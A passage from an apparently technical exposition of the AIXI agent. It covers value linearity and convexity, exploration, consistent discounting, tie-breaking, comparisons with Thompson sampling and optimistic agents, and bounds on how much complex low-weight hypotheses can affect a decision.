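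In the example, the policy "press Right, then press Right again if it paid and Left if it did not" earns 2 in the good environment and 0.5 in the bad one. The weighted average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, as before, but this calculation needs no posterior weights after the first cycle.

Linearity also shows that AIXI is optimal in the sense that it has the highest average reward over all environments, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues stress that it does not earn the highest reward in every environment. Different weights could change how the policies rank.

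### The optimal value is only convex

The optimal value does not obey the same equation. It satisfies an inequality:

V*(ξ, h) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) × V*(ν, h), over all environments ν.

The left side is the value of a single policy used in every environment, while the right side uses the best policy for each environment. To prove the inequality, take a policy that is optimal in the mixture. By linearity, its value is a weighted average of its values in the individual environments. In each environment, this policy earns at most the optimal value for that environment, so replacing every term with the optimal value cannot lower the sum.

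With two cycles left, the example gives the following figures for different weights on the good environment:

| Weight on the good environment | Optimal value under the mixture | Average if the agent knew the environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The difference between the last two columns is the expected reward the agent loses by not knowing the environment, and it is zero only when the agent is certain. Each policy's value is a straight line when plotted against the weight. The line for "Always press Left" is flat at 1.0, and the line for the policy that tries Right and then adapts rises from 0.5 to 2.0. The optimal value is the highest line at each weight, so it stays flat until the two lines cross at a weight of 1/3 and then rises. A curve made this way is convex, meaning that it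 can bend upwards but never downwards.

### How much the rule explores

Convexity also explains why the agent explores. The agent expects each weight to stay the same, on average, after the next percept. For example, if the good environment has weight 0.4 and the agent presses Right, that weight will become 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, so its average is still 0.4. But because the optimal value is convex in the weights, spreading them out never lowers the average optimal value and can raise it.

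In the example, the best expected reward for the second cycle is 0.5 if the agent has learned nothing, and averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 if it has tried Right. Trying Right first therefore raises the expected reward in the second cycle by 0.2. It lowers the expected reward in the first cycle by 0.1, because Right has an expected reward of 0.4 and Left has 0.5. If the agent discounts the second cycle by a factor γ, the gain is only 0.2 × γ, and exploring is better only if γ is greater than 0.5.

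The information is more valuable when more cycles remain. With n cycles left and no discounting, pressing Right first is better whenever the weight on the good environment exceeds 1/(n + 1). The threshold is 1/2 with one cycle left, 1/3 with two, and 1/100 with 99. An agent with many cycles left will therefore test even a rather unlikely hypothesis if the test sacrifices little reward and success would increase reward in every later cycle.

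Many practical learning agents explore because their designers add a novelty bonus to the reward. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI explores only where it expects the information to be useful. Suppose the example had a third button that gives no reward and shows a new random picture each time. A novelty bonus could keep an agent pressing this button, but AIXI would never press it, because the pictures reveal nothing about Right. AIXI also stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain.

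A Bayesian agent like AIXI explores, but not enough to investigate every environment completely. Leike often treats such an agent as only exploiting what it knows, while noting that this is not true.

### Keeping to the plan

A policy assigns an action to every history, so AIXI's policy is in effect a complete plan that it could draw up before the first cycle. With a suitable discount, updating its weights partway through cannot lead AIXI to prefer a different plan.

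If AIXI follows a plan that was optimal at the start, it will not find a better continuation after any history h it reaches. If a better continuation existed, using it in the original plan after h would have raised the plan's value at the start by the improvement multiplied by the probability of h and by the share of the discount weight remaining after h. The original plan would then not have been optimal.

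Updating on the history doesn't affect this argument, because the plan already accounts for what each history would reveal. In the example, the initial plan includes pressing Left if Right pays nothing. When that happens, the weight on the good environment falls to 0 and Left is the best action.

The argument requires exact optimality. Leike notes that a policy that is almost optimal at the start may be far from optimal later. For example, a policy whose initial value is within 0.001 of the best possible may still do very badly after a history with probability below 0.001.

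The argument also requires the agent to keep the same relative weights on future cycles as time passes. Many people do not do this. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) determine which discounts avoid such reversals. They let the agent use a different list of weights at each age. The agent keeps to its plans in all environments if and only if the weights at each age are the original weights for the remaining cycles, all multiplied by the same positive number.

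One direction of the proof is simple because multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change which policy is best. For the other direction, suppose the relative weight of two future cycles changes as the agent ages. Then some environment offers a choice between a reward in one cycle and a reward in the other, with the amounts set so that the agent prefers one at first and the other later.

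Lattimore and Hutter also show how badly an inconsistent agent can do. In their example, an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes. The reward is 1/2 in the first cycle, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third, and so on. An agent that always weighs the present cycle and the next one equally, and ignores the rest, decides in the first cycle to wait for 2/3. In the second cycle it decides to wait for 3/4, and it keeps waiting forever. An agent with a geometric discount of γ = 0.9 plans from the start to collect 3/4 in the third cycle, and it does so.

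If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, the geometric discount is the only consistent one. Lattimore and Hutter trace this result to Robert Strotz's 1955 work. Other choices are consistent if the weights can also depend on the date, including a fixed lifetime and a weight of 1/t² for the reward in cycle t. With the 1/t² weights, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, so it can become more far-sighted without abandoning its earlier plans.

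Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss from an inconsistent discount is at most roughly the sum of the changes in the weights, so small inconsistencies such as rounding errors do little harm. They also consider an agent that knows its weights will change and treats its future selves as the other players in a game. This game always has a stable plan, but it may have several with different rewards. The waiting example has two, with rewards of 1/2 and 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter take this as another reason to choose a consistent discount.

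### When an optimal policy exists

An agent can maximise value only if some policy attains the maximum. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists in every environment if there are finitely many actions and percepts, the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum. The mixture ξ is an environment in AIXI's class, so the result applies to it.

The proof relies on the distant future having little weight. If two policies agree for the first k cycles, their values differ by at most the share of the discount weight that comes after cycle k. There are only finitely many ways to act in the first k cycles, so any sequence of better and better policies has a subsequence whose members agree for longer and longer and converge to a limiting policy. Since late differences hardly affect the value, the limiting policy attains the value that the sequence was approaching.

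The waiting example shows that without discounting, an agent may have no best policy. If the agent weights all cycles equally, waiting one more cycle always increases the reward, so there is no best time to collect it. The values of policies that collect later and later approach 1, but the limiting policy is to wait forever, which earns 0. An infinite set of actions can cause the same problem in a single cycle. If action number n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, every action is worse than the next.

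With unbounded rewards, the expected reward may not even be a finite number, so the choice of utility function needs conditions of its own.

### Ties

More than one policy can be optimal, because actions can tie for the highest value under the mixture. The definition does not specify which of the tied actions AIXI takes. The margin is the difference in value under the mixture between the best action and the second best. In the Left and Right example with two cycles remaining, the values per cycle are 0.55 for pressing Right first and 0.50 for pressing Left first, so the margin is 0.05. If the weight on the good environment were 1/3 instead of 0.4, the two actions would tie.

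Leike and Hutter allow any way of breaking ties, and Leike also lets the agent choose at random. Hutter suggests the policy that comes first in alphabetical order, only to make the definition specific. Because ties can be broken in different ways, AIXI is, strictly speaking, a family of policies with equal value under the mixture.

How the agent breaks a tie doesn't affect its expected reward, but it can greatly affect its actual reward. At a weight of 1/3, pressing Right first earns 2 in the good environment and 0.5 in the bad one, while pressing Left in both cycles earns 1 in either. Both options have an expected reward of 1, so the agent has no grounds for preferring one over the other.

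Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which every action ties for the highest expected reward throughout a finite lifetime. An AIXI agent built on that machine still maximises expected reward, but its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

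## Acting on the mixture compared with acting on one hypothesis

AIXI averages over all environments. An agent could instead select a single hypothesis, do whatever is best if that hypothesis is true, and reconsider as percepts come in. It might select the most probable hypothesis, draw one at random, or take the most favourable one that is still plausible.

### An action that is best under no hypothesis

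The difference shows up even in a single choice. Take an agent that has four actions and gives equal weight to three hypotheses:

| Action | Reward under hypothesis 1 | Reward under hypothesis 2 | Reward under hypothesis 3 | Expected reward under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

AIXI picks D by a margin of 0.27, even though D is not the best action under any single hypothesis. An agent certain of hypothesis 1 would take A, and an agent certain of either of the other two would take B or C.

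AIXI picks D because it averages each action's value over the hypotheses, rather than counting the hypotheses under which each action is best. By that count, A, B and C would score one each and D would score zero, but the count ignores the size of the gains and losses. If hypothesis 1 is true, the agent gets 0.4 less reward by choosing D instead of A, and 1 less by choosing B or C.

Adding hypotheses makes the contrast sharper. Suppose there are a hundred equally weighted hypotheses, each with its own action that gives a reward of 1 only under that hypothesis. D would not be the best action under any of them, but its expected reward would still be 0.6, compared with 0.01 for each of the other actions.

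### The most probable hypothesis

In each cycle, an agent following the maximum a posteriori rule finds the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, works out the optimal policy for the environment it describes, and takes the action this policy prescribes. It then uses the new percept to update the weights of all the hypotheses.

Under the minimum description length (MDL) rule, the agent acts on the hypothesis ν with the smallest K(ν) − log₂ ν(h). Here K(ν) is the length of the hypothesis's program, and −log₂ ν(h) is the number of bits needed to encode the percepts in the history h using ν. With the universal prior, this is the same as the maximum a posteriori rule, because the posterior weight of ν is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(h), which is largest when K(ν) − log₂ ν(h) is smallest. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) also allows a constant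 that sets how much fit to the history counts relative to the brevity of the program.

Aslanides describes a stricter version, in which the agent keeps the shortest hypothesis until it receives a percept that has probability zero under that hypothesis. This works in deterministic environments but fails when chance is involved. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the shortest hypothesis is that it is fair, no sequence of tosses can rule that hypothesis out. The rule with two lengths handles this case. A hundred tosses with 70 heads take 100 bits to encode under the fair coin and about 88 under the 70% coin, so the agent switches if the program for the 70% coin is less than about 12 bits longer than the program for the fair coin.

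In the four-action case, the weights are equal, so the agent takes A, B or C depending on how it breaks the tie. The problem would remain without a tie: with weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the agent would take A for an expected reward of 0.34.

An agent that acts on one hypothesis also has no reason to explore. In the earlier two-button example, the environment in which Right gives no reward has weight 0.6. With two cycles remaining, a maximum a posteriori agent therefore presses Left twice for a total reward of 1.0, while AIXI tries Right for an expected total of 1.1. The maximum a posteriori agent learns nothing about Right from pressing Left, so it would keep pressing Left no matter how many cycles remained.

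If an agent acts only on the most probable hypothesis, its choice can depend on how finely the hypotheses are divided. Suppose pressing Right gives a reward of 1 under a hypothesis with weight 0.4, and 0 under two others with weight 0.3 each. The agent presses Right. If we split the first hypothesis into two versions with weight 0.2 each, which differ only in the colour of a lamp, the other two hypotheses become the most probable and the agent presses Left. Under the mixture, Right has an expected reward of 0.4 both before and after the split.

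### A hypothesis drawn at random

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a randomized rule for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapt it to environments that can depend on the entire history. The agent draws one hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior weight, follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis for a set number of cycles while updating the weights, and then draws again.

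The agent keeps each hypothesis it draws for an effective horizon, which is the number of cycles that contains all but a small share of the discount weight. With γ = 0.95 and a share of 5%, this is 59 cycles. The agent keeps the same hypothesis for this long because some hypotheses can be tested only by a long series of actions, and an agent that drew a new one every cycle might never complete the series.

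Persistence can also be wasteful. In the four-action case, Thompson sampling takes A, B or C with probability 1/3 each and never takes D. If the agent faces the same choice in every cycle and draws hypothesis 1, it takes A 59 times in a row, even if A gives no reward the first time. Thompson sampling does take less computation than planning in the whole mixture, because the agent only has to plan in one environment at a time.

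### The most favourable hypothesis

*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) develops the optimistic rule. Given a finite list of deterministic environments, the agent searches all pairs of a policy and an environment that fits the history for the pair with the highest value. It follows that policy until a percept contradicts the chosen environment, then deletes every contradicted environment from the list and searches again.

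When chance is involved, percepts rarely contradict a hypothesis outright, so the agent needs a rule for deciding which hypotheses are plausible. One option is to keep only those whose probability for the history is at least a fixed fraction of the highest on the list.

In the four-action case, A, B and C can each pay 1 and D can pay only 0.6, so an optimist never takes D.

Sunehag and Hutter give another example of how optimism differs from curiosity. One option has a return between 0 and 0.3, and another has a return between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that explores wherever it is most uncertain picks the first option because its range is wider, even though its best possible return is below the worst return of the other. An optimist never does this, but it would prefer a third option with a return between 0.2 and 0.85 to both, because 0.85 is the highest possible return. An agent that averages,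 treating all values within each range as equally likely, takes the option between 0.7 and 0.8, which has an expected return of 0.75, compared with 0.525 for the third option.

### When the choice repeats

In the single choice among four actions, all three rules have an expected reward of 1/3, while AIXI's is 0.6. The gap closes if the agent faces the same choice in every cycle. An optimist tries A, B and C in turn until one of them pays, and then stays with it. AIXI takes into account what each trial would reveal. Without discounting, the expected totals are:

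| Cycles left | Always taking D | Optimism | AIXI | AIXI's first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.6 | D |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | D |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | A, B or C |
| 10 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | A, B or C |

With three or more cycles left, AIXI experiments just as the optimist does.

### The argument for averaging

The usual defence of averaging starts from conditions on an agent's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which takes the probabilities as known, has four:

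1. Completeness: the agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then replacing Y with X in a lottery never makes the lottery worse.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

However, AIXI is not given the probability of each environment. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this problem in 1954 by deriving both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, take the rewards as given, as AIXI does, and derive only the probabilities.

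Their agent is about to observe one of finitely many outcomes. Somebody offers it a contract, which specifies a gain or loss for each outcome. Sunehag and Hutter assume the following:

1. The agent finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. A contract is acceptable exactly when the reverse contract, with gains and losses exchanged, is rejectable.
3. Adding acceptable contracts together, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives an acceptable contract.
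4. A contract that cannot lose is acceptable, and a contract that is certain to lose is not.

The agent therefore behaves as if it assigned a probability to each outcome. It accepts every contract with a positive expected reward and rejects every one with a negative expected reward.

The proof represents a contract with two outcomes as a point in the plane whose coordinates are the two payments. The third premise implies that the acceptable points form a wedge with its tip at zero. The first two imply that the wedge and its mirror image together cover the plane, and the fourth implies that the wedge is not the whole plane. The wedge must therefore be a half-plane, and the slope of its edge gives the probabilities. For example, if the agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing a contract that wins 3 if it rains and loses 1 if it does not, its probability of rain is 1/4.

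To compare two options, the agent considers a contract that pays the difference between them. In the four-action case, giving up D for A gains 0.4 under hypothesis 1 and loses 0.6 under each of the others. Giving up D for B or C does the same, except that the gain comes under hypothesis 2 or 3, respectively. If all three swaps were acceptable, their sum would be too, by the third premise. But the sum loses 0.8 whichever hypothesis is true, so accepting it would violate the fourth premise. The agent must therefore prefer D to at least one of A, B and C, and if it treats the three hypotheses alike, it must prefer D to all of them.

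To derive AIXI's rule, we take the unknown outcome to be the true environment. A policy is then a contract whose payoff is the policy's value in that environment. The premises imply that the agent has a weight for each environment and chooses the policy with the highest weighted average value.

AIXI has infinitely many hypotheses, so the argument needs another premise. Sunehag and Hutter require that the agent's decision on an infinite contract match its decision on any sufficiently long finite part of it. Otherwise, an agent could judge a contract by the long-run average of its payments over the list of environments, and no single environment would affect its decisions.

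Sunehag and Hutter treat a long series of decisions as one choice of policy, made at the start. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a requirement of dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent's later preferences must agree with its ranking of complete plans. AIXI meets this requirement if its discount is consistent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) justifies using discounted reward as the utility by adding a condition about time to the four classical axioms of expected utility.

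### Objections to the argument

The premises do not determine the weights. If the agent in the four-action case gave hypothesis 1 a weight of 0.7, it would take A and still satisfy every premise. Sunehag and Hutter object that a Bayesian agent's policy is optimal by definition under its own prior, but may do much worse in the true environment. They consider the universal prior a partial answer. That prior rests on a preference for simplicity, an assumption separate from the premises about contracts.

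Another objection is that an agent may be too unsure to have definite probabilities. The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave an example in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both preferences, since the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

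A worst-case rule does fit them. The agent considers a set of probability assignments and judges each option by its lowest expected reward. The urn may contain no black balls, so black has a worst-case probability of 0, compared with 1/3 for red. "Black or yellow" always has a probability of 2/3, while "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this kind of rule in 1989.

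Sunehag and Hutter regard Ellsberg's result as evidence that the classical theory describes people poorly, but they still recommend it as a principle for designing agents. Someone who finds the preferences in the urn example reasonable will reject their way of comparing options, because it requires the agent to rank the two "or" bets in the same order as the bets on black and red alone. Yellow pays the same in both "or" bets, so it cancels out of the difference.

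The worst-case rule also chooses D in the four-action case, because D is the only action that guarantees a nonzero reward. If D gave a reward of only 0.3, the worst-case rule would still choose it, while averaging would favour A, B or C. But the worst-case rule can't guide an agent with AIXI's list of hypotheses unless something first narrows the list. For every action, the full list contains an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever, so all actions have the same worst case.

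Optimists reject different premises. Sunehag and Hutter note that an agent making decisions in sequence does not accept several contracts at once, so it need not care that three swaps would add up to a certain loss. It may also have to accept a contract to learn its outcome. They therefore let the agent accept both a contract and its reverse, and apply the rule about sums only to rejected contracts. The resulting agent has a set of probability assignments and accepts a contract if its expected reward is positive under at least one of them.

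This is a good reason for optimism in agents that can plan only a short way ahead, since they would otherwise undervalue information. This reason is weaker for AIXI, which plans for its whole life and already counts the value of what it will learn. Sunehag and Hutter consider the strict premises appropriate for an agent that can plan this way.

### Where the other rules do better in the long run

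AIXI is optimal under its own mixture, but another rule can do better in a particular environment if AIXI's weights lead it to stop exploring too early.

Sunehag and Hutter give an example with six positions in a row. The agent starts at the left end, where the reward is 0, and the four middle positions each give −1. The right end gives +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. In this example, the agent gives the two environments equal weight and discounts future rewards with γ = 0.9. If the right end is good, walking there and staying yields a discounted total of about 3.1. If it is bad, walking there and back yields about −6.1. The average is about −1.5, which is worse than the 0 for staying at the left end, so AIXI stays there and never learns which environment it is in. An optimistic agent walks to the right end and, if the reward there is good, collects 1 in every cycle from then on.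 AIXI would make the same trip if γ were above about 0.93.

Optimism and Thompson sampling have long-run guarantees that AIXI lacks. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Thompson sampling's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment on the agent's list. In *Optimistic agents are asymptotically optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter prove a similar result for optimism when the list is finite. The maximum a posteriori rule also lacks such a guarantee, because it never explores on purpose.

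These guarantees compare the agent with the best it could still do after its own past actions. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent that destroys itself meets this standard from then on, because no action could improve its situation. In an environment with traps, an optimistic agent may enter one because a plausible hypothesis predicts a high reward there, and a Thompson sampling agent may enter one because it happened to draw that hypothesis. AIXI weighs the possible loss against the possible gain before it acts, although it too can fall into a trap if the weights it gives to hypotheses are misleading.

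## Why a multitude of complex hypotheses need not upset the choice

AIXI averages over every computable environment, and almost all of these have long programs. There are 2^n strings of n bits, which is about 10^301 for n = 1,000. A few short programs might describe the agent's surroundings well and imply high reward for one action, while an enormous number of long ones describe worlds where that action leads to disaster. Each long program has very little weight, but together they might have enough to determine the choice.

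Whether they can depends on their combined weight, and on how much the agent's actions matter in the environments they describe.

### The combined weight of long programs

Kraft's inequality limits the combined weight of all programs to 1, so most long strings cannot be programs. Bédard gives a sharper bound as an exercise: at most 2^(n − K(n) + c) programs of n bits halt, where c is a constant. If n is a number near a million with no pattern in its digits, K(n) is about 20 or more. If we ignore the constant, at most one string in a million of that length is a program that halts.

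If we add up the weights length by length, the total rises but never passes 1, so it must level off. Therefore, for any positive number δ (delta), however small, the programs longer than some length together weigh less than δ.

The agent decides by posterior weights, however, and the history can raise the weights of complex hypotheses. An environment gives the history h a probability of at most 1, so Bayes' rule can multiply the weight of a group of environments by at most 1/ξ(h). Suppose the true environment is deterministic and has a complexity of 20 bits. By dominance, ξ(h) never falls below 2^(−20), so no group's weight can grow by more than a factor of about a million. A group with a prior weight of 2^(−30) therefore always stays below 0.1%.

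When the environment involves chance, ξ(h) keeps falling, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. The odds of the same group against the true environment start at 2^(−10), and their expected value never rises, so the probability that they ever reach 1 to 10 is at most about 1%.

### Many programs for one environment

Many long programs describe the same environments as shorter ones. Suppose an environment has a 20-bit program, and the reference machine has an instruction to skip the next 1,000 bits. Those bits can be filled in 2^1,000 ways, so the environment also has 2^1,000 padded programs. If the skip instruction takes 25 bits, including the number 1,000, each padded program has 1,045 bits. Their total weight is 2^1,000 × 2^(−1,045) = 2^(−45), which increases the environment's weight by about one part in 33 million in the coin-toss form of ξ. The form that uses K counts only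 the shortest program, so the padded programs add nothing to it.

Other kinds of duplicates can add more. Bédard gives the example of an output with three programs of the minimal length K and four programs one bit longer. Their combined weight is 5 × 2^(−K). Levin's coding theorem shows that a single constant limits this factor, which is 5 here, for all outputs, however long. If an output has a very large number of long programs, it must also have a short one.

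Programs that read random bits also form large families. Troiani and Murfet construct a fixed machine that draws the parameters of a statistical model at random and then draws data from the model. The number of programs that produce the data on this machine grows without limit as the data get longer. Their total weight stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability that the whole model gives to the data, however long the data are, so they amount to a single hypothesis in the agent's average.

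### How far the remaining hypotheses can move a value

Now divide the environments into two groups. The agent keeps one and sets aside the other, which has posterior weight δ. The value of a policy is the weighted average of its values in the single environments, so for every policy π

V(π, ξ, h) = kept(π) + rest(π).

Here kept(π) is the sum of w(ν | h) × V(π, ν, h) over the kept environments, and rest(π) is the same sum over the others. Each V(π, ν, h) lies between 0 and 1, and the weights in rest(π) add up to δ, so rest(π) lies between 0 and δ.

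To compare actions, let Q(h, a) be the highest value of any policy that takes action a after h, as before. Let Q_kept(h, a) be the highest kept(π) among the same policies. Then

Q_kept(h, a) ≤ Q(h, a) ≤ Q_kept(h, a) + δ.

The left side holds because, among policies that take a, the one with the highest kept(π) has at least that value in the whole mixture, since the other environments can only add to it. The right side holds because no policy that takes a can get more than Q_kept(h, a) from the kept environments or more than δ from the others. Setting the other environments aside therefore lowers each action's best value by between 0 and δ.

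If the best action leads the second best by more than δ, the omitted environments cannot change the choice. They can add at most δ to the second-best action's expected reward, and in the worst case they add nothing to the best action's. This holds whether the agent measures the lead using all the environments or only the kept ones.

If the margin is smaller, the agent may choose differently without the second group, but its loss is limited. A policy that maximises kept(π) falls short of the best value under the whole mixture by at most δ. With δ = 0.03, some possible cases are:

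| Kept environments contribute to A | Kept environments contribute to B | Full value of A | Full value of B | Most that choosing A can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.03 |

In the first row, A is better whatever the other environments are like. In the second row, the other environments can put B ahead, but only if they add almost nothing to A and almost the full 0.03 to B. B's lead is then at most 0.01.

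The proof does not depend on the number of environments in the second group. A million hypotheses that favour B, or infinitely many, can add no more to B's expected reward than a single hypothesis with the same total weight. But the agent still has to take that total into account. In the earlier example with a hundred equally weighted hypotheses, an agent that ignored every hypothesis with a weight below 2% would ignore all of them and have no basis for choosing.

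The bound is often pessimistic because it assumes that, in the environments set aside, the whole reward depends on the agent's choice. In some of these environments, the rewards are the same whatever the agent does. They add the same amount to the value of every action, so they don't affect which action is best. If two thirds of the 3% belongs to such environments, a margin above 0.01 is enough. More generally, each environment counts only in proportion to the difference between the best and worst values that policies can reach in it.

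An environment where later actions matter but the present one does not can still affect the comparison between A and B. The agent may plan different later actions after A than after B, and those actions may earn different rewards in that environment.

### Differences that lie far in the future

Discounting gives a second bound, which holds whatever weights the hypotheses have and underlies the existence of an optimal policy. If two policies agree for the first k cycles, their values differ by at most the fraction of the total discount weight that remains after cycle k. Leike and Hutter, who take this lemma from Lattimore, write the fraction as Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁, where Γₖ is the sum of the discount weights from cycle k onwards. The bound holds in every environment because the values of the two policies from cycle k + 1 onwards can differ by at most 1.

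With a geometric discount, this share is γ^k. It falls below 1% after 90 cycles if γ = 0.95, and after about 4,600 cycles if γ = 0.999. With a weight of 1/t² on cycle t, the share falls to 1% after about 60 cycles for a new agent, but takes about 99,000 more cycles for an agent that is already 1,000 cycles old.

The same reasoning applies to one policy in two environments that give the same probabilities for the next k cycles. This matters because a simple environment has many complicated variants that behave exactly like it for a long time and then change. One variant may give the usual rewards for 2^100 cycles and reverse them afterwards. No evidence from the first 2^100 cycles can distinguish it from the simple environment. But an agent with γ = 0.95 can treat the two as the same, because rewards after 2^100 cycles have practically no effect on the value of any policy.

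The two bounds can be combined. Suppose the agent replaces each of these late-changing environments with its simple relative, which changes any value by at most s, and ignores other environments with combined weight δ. The replacement could overstate A's value by s and understate B's by s, so A remains the choice if its margin over B exceeds δ + 2s. If δ = 0.03, γ = 0.95 and each replaced environment agrees with its simple relative for at least 100 cycles, s is about 0.006 and a margin of 0.042 is sufficient.

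### How slowly the tail shrinks

It would be useful to know how many hypotheses an agent has to keep to make δ small. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Chaitin's Omega and an Algorithmic Phase Transition*, shows how bad the answer can be with a simple device he calls the counting machine. Each of its programs specifies a number N, and the machine prints N ones and halts. So that the machine knows where the program ends, N comes after its own length, which comes after the length of that length, and so on. The weight of all its programs is exactly 1, and it spreads out like this:

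| Programs longer than | Combined weight |
|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 |
| 6 bits | 1/16 |
| 13 bits | 1/32 |
| 140 bits | 1/64 |
| about 1.7 × 10^38 bits | 1/128 |

Halving the remaining weight from 1/64 to 1/128 requires going from programs of 140 bits to programs that no physical computer could store. A universal machine can simulate the counting machine, so it behaves the same way up to a constant factor. If the simulation needs a 20-bit header, programs longer than about 1.7 × 10^38 bits have a combined weight of at least 2^(−27) on the universal machine.

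The counting machine's weights are computable, but Schmidhuber then alters the machine so that a program specifying n must also contain B(n) further bits, where B is the busy-beaver function. Tibor Radó introduced this function in 1962. B(n) is the largest number of marks that a Turing machine with n states can print before it halts, and it eventually outgrows every computable function. Universal machines can imitate the altered machine too, so no computable rate limits how slowly their tails shrink.

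*Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) studies the same question for a numbered list of objects with weights 2^(−K), such as AIXI's list of environments. For each n, the weights after some position add up to less than 2^(−n), and the first such position grows faster than any computable function of n.

No program can compute, for every n, a position f(n) after which all the environments together weigh less than 2^(−n). If one could, the environment right after f(n) would have a short description, consisting of n and the program for f, so its complexity would be at most K(n) plus a constant. For n = 1,000 this might be 60 bits, which would give that one environment a weight of 2^(−60). This contradicts the requirement that all the environments after f(1,000) together weigh less than 2^(−1,000).

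*Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) gives the comparison in another form, stating that the tail of any computable series with a finite sum is at most a constant times the tail of the universal weights. For example, the series with terms 1/(n × (log₂ n)²) has a finite sum, and the terms after the first 2^1,000 add up to about 0.0007. The universal weights after the same point must add up to at least some fixed fraction of this, and the same holds for every computable series that converges more slowly.

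Andreev also has a result that limits how much a multitude of environments can weigh together. For a suitable constant c, once the list has passed every environment whose own weight is at least 2^(−(n + K(n) + c)), the infinitely many that remain weigh less than 2^(−n) in total. Since K(n) is little more than the logarithm of n, this limit on their total weight exceeds the limit on each one by a factor that grows only slightly faster than n. For n = 1,000, the factor is in the thousands, times a constant.

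A computer can search for programs and add up the weights of those it finds, but the running total gives little guidance about how much weight remains. Bédard proves that Chaitin's constant, the total weight of all halting programs, has random digits. *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) shows that any computable series with a random sum converges about as slowly as the series of universal weights. Kraft's inequality still gives one usable bound. If the programs found so far have a total weight of 0.90, the rest can weigh at most 0.10. But if the true total is 0.95, this bound will never fall below 0.05, and no general method can determine how much of that 0.05 belongs to programs still to be found.

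The slow tail does not affect AIXI, because AIXI's definition averages over all the hypotheses. The tail is a problem for anyone who wants to predict AIXI's choice from a finite list of hypotheses, or to build an agent that uses such a list. They know that some finite list is long enough, but in general they cannot compute which one.

### Small margins and the agent's own weights

The margin may also be too small for the bound to help. Leike and Hutter built a reference machine on which all actions tie. The margin there is zero, so slightly raising the weight of any hypothesis that distinguishes between the actions could break the tie. Near-ties are also common in less contrived settings, such as when two actions lead to almost the same situation. The agent then loses little expected reward if it picks the worse action, but an observer cannot predict its choice without knowing the weights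 very precisely.

The limit of δ on the loss applies to a whole policy, so it does not grow with the number of decisions, provided the agent sets hypotheses aside once and follows the resulting policy from then on. If it instead sets aside a new group of weight δ in every cycle, the losses can add up to as much as δ/(1 − γ) under a geometric discount. For δ = 0.03 and γ = 0.95, that is 0.6, more than half of the scale.

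A hypothesis with little weight now may also gain weight later. Under the agent's own probabilities, the weight of the group it sets aside never increases on average, so a group that starts at 3% has at most a 6% chance of ever reaching 50%. If it does, a policy that ignores the group may do very badly from then on, but the expected loss of at most 0.03 already includes this possibility.

All these figures use the agent's own weights. An expected loss of 0.03 may mean a 3% chance of losing everything, and if the true environment is one the agent set aside, the agent may lose the full value of 1. Whether a hypothesis is complex also depends on the reference machine. A harmful hypothesis may have a short program on that machine and therefore a large weight, in which case δ can be small only if the agent keeps that hypothesis.

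### Whether opposite hypotheses cancel

Some people would ignore complex hypotheses for a different reason. They argue that for every one that favours an action, another opposes it, so their effects cancel. Cannell's *The Generalized Anti-Pascal Principle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses AIXI to argue for a version of this. It responds to a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $5 and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stakes are so large that an agent that maximises expected utility may seem obliged to pay.

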